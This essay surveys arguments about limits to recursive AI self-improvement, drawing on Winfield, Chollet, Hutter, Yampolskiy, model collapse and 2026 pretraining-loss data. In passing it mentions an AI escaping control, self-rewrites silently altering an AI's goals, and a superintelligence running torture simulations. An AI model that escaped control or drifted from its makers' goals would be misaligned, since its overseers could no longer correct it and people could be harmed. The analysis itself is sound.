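A single AI needs far less energy than this, but Alan Winfield argued in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (2014) that evolving one artificially would probably take a prohibitive amount. He based this on an estimate of the energy natural evolution used to produce humans, including the species they evolved alongside. The paper was partly a reply to people who hoped to evolve an intelligent machine.

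But according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. If H100s run at a third of their peak speed, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 117 gigawatt-hours, including servers and cooling. A one-gigawatt power station produces that much in about five days. Winfield may be right about evolution, but AI developers don't have to repeat it, because they start with text written by people who had already evolved.

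Experiments also take time, however clever the experimenter is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who has to choose which idea to test next. With probability β the researcher spots the best idea available. Otherwise the choice is random and succeeds with probability r, the share of ideas that are any good. The chance of choosing a good idea is then

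$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r.$$

Suppose an ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligence has 0.9. If half of all ideas are good, the superintelligence finds the next good one only 1.7 times as fast as the researcher. If one idea in 100 is good, the superintelligence is 8.3 times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, because that is the ratio of the two βs. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect chooser took 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were 100 times faster.

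The limit of nine is proved for the model, and it depends on the numbers Luuk chose. If people spot the best idea only one time in 1,000, the limit is 900. Luuk also assumes that ideas are tested one at a time and that nobody can invent a quicker test, while a real AI could run thousands of tests in parallel. Luuk accepts that trial and error can go much faster in purely digital fields. Scanning a brain or building a Dyson sphere would involve many slow physical tests, but most AI research happens on computers.

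Long training runs could slow self-improvement. The LessWrong user gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that outsiders usually estimate three to four months for a leading lab's largest training runs. If every new generation of AI needs such a run, there can be only three or four generations a year, even if the AI doing the research thinks a million times faster than people do. Labs can shorten the wait somewhat by improving a model after its main training or by finding algorithms that reduce training time.

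### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argues in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that what a mind can do depends on its body, surroundings and culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. He suggests that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also notes that no single human has designed a machine more intelligent than a human. If such a machine is ever built, he says, a civilisation will build it, using its libraries, computers and thousands of specialists.

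Chollet supports this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. They show that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Similarly, if every sequence of zeros and ones is equally likely, any rule for guessing the next digit is right half the time on average. The theorems are correct, but we don't face all possible problems equally often. Yudkowsky pointed out in a reply to Chollet that the real world is full of regularities, and a mind that is good at finding them has an advantage almost everywhere, including in places unlike the one where it evolved, as when humans worked out how to reach the Moon.

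The rest of Chollet's argument plausibly explains how humans became so capable. Language models are partial evidence for it, since they learned most of what they know from human writing. But that means an AI can already draw on human civilisation, and a million copies that shared their discoveries could develop a culture of their own.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) whether there is a highest possible intelligence. He and Shane Legg had earlier defined the intelligence of an agent π as

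$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

Here μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. V is the agent's expected performance there, from 0 to 1. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. Hutter had also described AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, but no computer could run it.

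Intelligence in Hutter's sense has a provable maximum, but the proof doesn't show how close people are to it. People have reached the limit at noughts and crosses, because a child can learn to play perfectly and no superintelligence could do better. Computers showed that the best human chess players were far below the limit in that game. Nobody has found a reason to think that designing AI is more like noughts and crosses than chess.

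### Programs that rewrite themselves

Roman Yampolskiy lists a wider range of obstacles in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), including the laws of physics, problems in logic and accumulated mistakes. A bug that is harmless at first can survive many rewrites before it causes trouble. If each rewrite has a 1 percent chance of adding a serious error that nobody notices, an AI that rewrites itself 300 times has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. Such an error could also change the AI's goals, so it might accidentally lose its cruelty or its kindness.

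The problems in logic concern how an AI could know that its successor is better. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Martin Löb's theorem creates a related difficulty for an AI that requires proof. A consistent system of mathematics can't prove in general that everything it proves is true, so the AI can't use its own system to certify a successor that reasons with the same one.

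Both theorems are undisputed, but neither prevents an AI from improving itself. Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but an AI only has to check the programs it wants to run, and it can write them to be easy to check. It can also accept good evidence instead of proof, as engineers do. The theorems are a bigger problem for safety, because they make it harder to guarantee that a successor will keep its maker's goals.

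Another result limits what a program can gain when it is cut off from the world. Suppose a program p<sub>0</sub> rewrites itself with no outside data, and call the result after t steps p<sub>t</sub>. Anyone who has p<sub>0</sub> and knows the number t can reproduce p<sub>t</sub> by running the program for that long. If K is again the length of the shortest description, then

$$K(p_t) \le K(p_0) + K(t) + c,$$

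where c is a small constant. Writing down the number t takes about log<sub>2</sub> t bits, plus a little to mark where it ends. After a trillion steps, the program can therefore contain only 40 bits or so more information than it started with. Random numbers would add more bits, but they would be noise. Information theory has a similar rule, the data processing inequality, by which nothing computed from a set of data can carry more information about the world than the data did.

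These results explain why no AI could work out whether Ruth stole a coin at nine if her records don't settle it. They limit ability much less. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and played against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The rules already determined which moves were good, but the program had to compute to find them. Mathematics works the same way. In November 2026, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in the subject.

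### Learning from their own answers

Go and mathematics are also alike in that a computer can check the result. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that AI systems improve themselves most where the check is strongest. The strongest checks are programs that verify proofs, and the weakest is a model's evaluation of its own work.

An influential study they cite found that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse. In another study, nine models revised their translations of literary texts in seven language pairs. Style improved more than accuracy, and more consistently. Unaided revision works better when the requirement is explicit. For example, a model can count its words and cut an essay to 500, but it may not find out why an argument is wrong by rereading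 it.

Training on unchecked output can even make a model worse, which is called model collapse. Suppose a program learns the average and the variance (how spread out the values are) of people's heights from 100 measurements. It then generates 100 heights from what it learned, learns again from those, and so on. With the usual formula, the estimated variance shrinks by an average of 1 percent each round, because small samples tend to miss the extremes. After 100 rounds it has fallen by 63 percent on average, and very tall and very short people have nearly disappeared from the data. Fresh measurements would prevent this.

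Chen and colleagues conclude that, on current evidence, the need for outside checks, collapse and limited computing power still hold back open-ended self-improvement. They note that they can see only what companies publish, so they may be missing the most advanced work. The need for outside checks is less of an obstacle to AI research than it might seem, because a lab can check many improvements by measuring them. The best example is a figure OpenAI published in November 2026.

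### The record of pretraining loss

Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, teaches it to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that multiplying the computing power by ten reduced the loss by only about 11 percent. Dettmers argues that steady gains in AI in general take exponentially growing resources.

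OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of the company's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. An OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. As the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability given to the right token rises from 37 to 47 percent.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes less than one at the new rate.

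OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. According to gw, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power it already had. This explanation fits the dates without assuming that an explosion has begun.

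The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Progress was so slow in that period that any recovery looks dramatic by comparison. He also mentions a worry that a change in how the models divide text into tokens distorted the record. He doubts another worry, that the way the scores were measured produced the shape of the curve.

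Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures that Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December.

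| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI made o1 and o3 far more capable than GPT-4o mainly by training them to reason at length, with almost no change in how well they predict text. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but is less capable than o1 or o3.

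Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, though he still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research. This is strong evidence against the view that each advance needs a much larger training run. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic said "most" of its 2026 models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so its largest ones may have used more. Labs also need chips for the experiments that produce better algorithms, and the size of the final training run doesn't include those experiments.

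Nobody knows how much further the loss can fall. It can't reach zero, because some text is unpredictable, such as a random password in a program. OpenAI expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five months, but that rate came from two years of saved-up research and may not last.

### Research without a clear target

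AI does less well once the easy gains are gone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a July 2026 test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 percent took them about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. They were better value than people on small budgets, but people became cheaper above a threshold of at most about $3,300.

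This contest had a clear target, and the agents still ran short of good ideas. The person who runs it thought about 70 percent of their ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original. Everyday research is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in those companies' real work are much shorter than forecasts based on tests predict, and that the gap is growing. Stronger models have come out since METR's test, so the exact figures are out of date, but the difference between solving a set problem and running a research programme is probably real.

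In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. They think the last step is the slowest. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, and adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence.

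Their argument is convincing for hospitals but much weaker for AI labs, which adopt their own tools as soon as the tools work. They also assume that people decide where AI may act. A hospital can refuse to buy a superintelligence, but that wouldn't directly delay a dictator who already owns one or an AI that has escaped control. Slow adoption would still delay them indirectly if it left AI companies with less money for chips.

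### Which limits matter first

Electricity, chip production and the time experiments take are the limits most likely to slow AI down in the next few years, but none of them stops AI at the human level. The need for outside checks also matters now, though much less in mathematics and programming than in politics.

Hutter's maximum, the Landauer limit on the energy of computing and the speed of light, by contrast, would matter only to an AI far more capable than humans. Light takes almost 17 minutes to cross a Dyson sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, a message from the far side would seem to take 32 years to arrive. An AI that filled such a sphere would be more like a civilisation of distant cities than a single mind, and its parts might come to disagree.

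The evidence from 2026 refutes some of the stronger claims. Training a capable AI takes far less energy than evolution did, better models don't always need much larger training runs, and an AI can discover important things that no human knew. The evidence hasn't refuted the more modest claim that returns eventually diminish.

Physical limits matter more than theoretical ones for torture simulations, because better training algorithms do little to reduce the computing power that emulations need. A superintelligence might therefore exist for years before anyone, including the AI itself, built enough hardware to emulate everyone alive.
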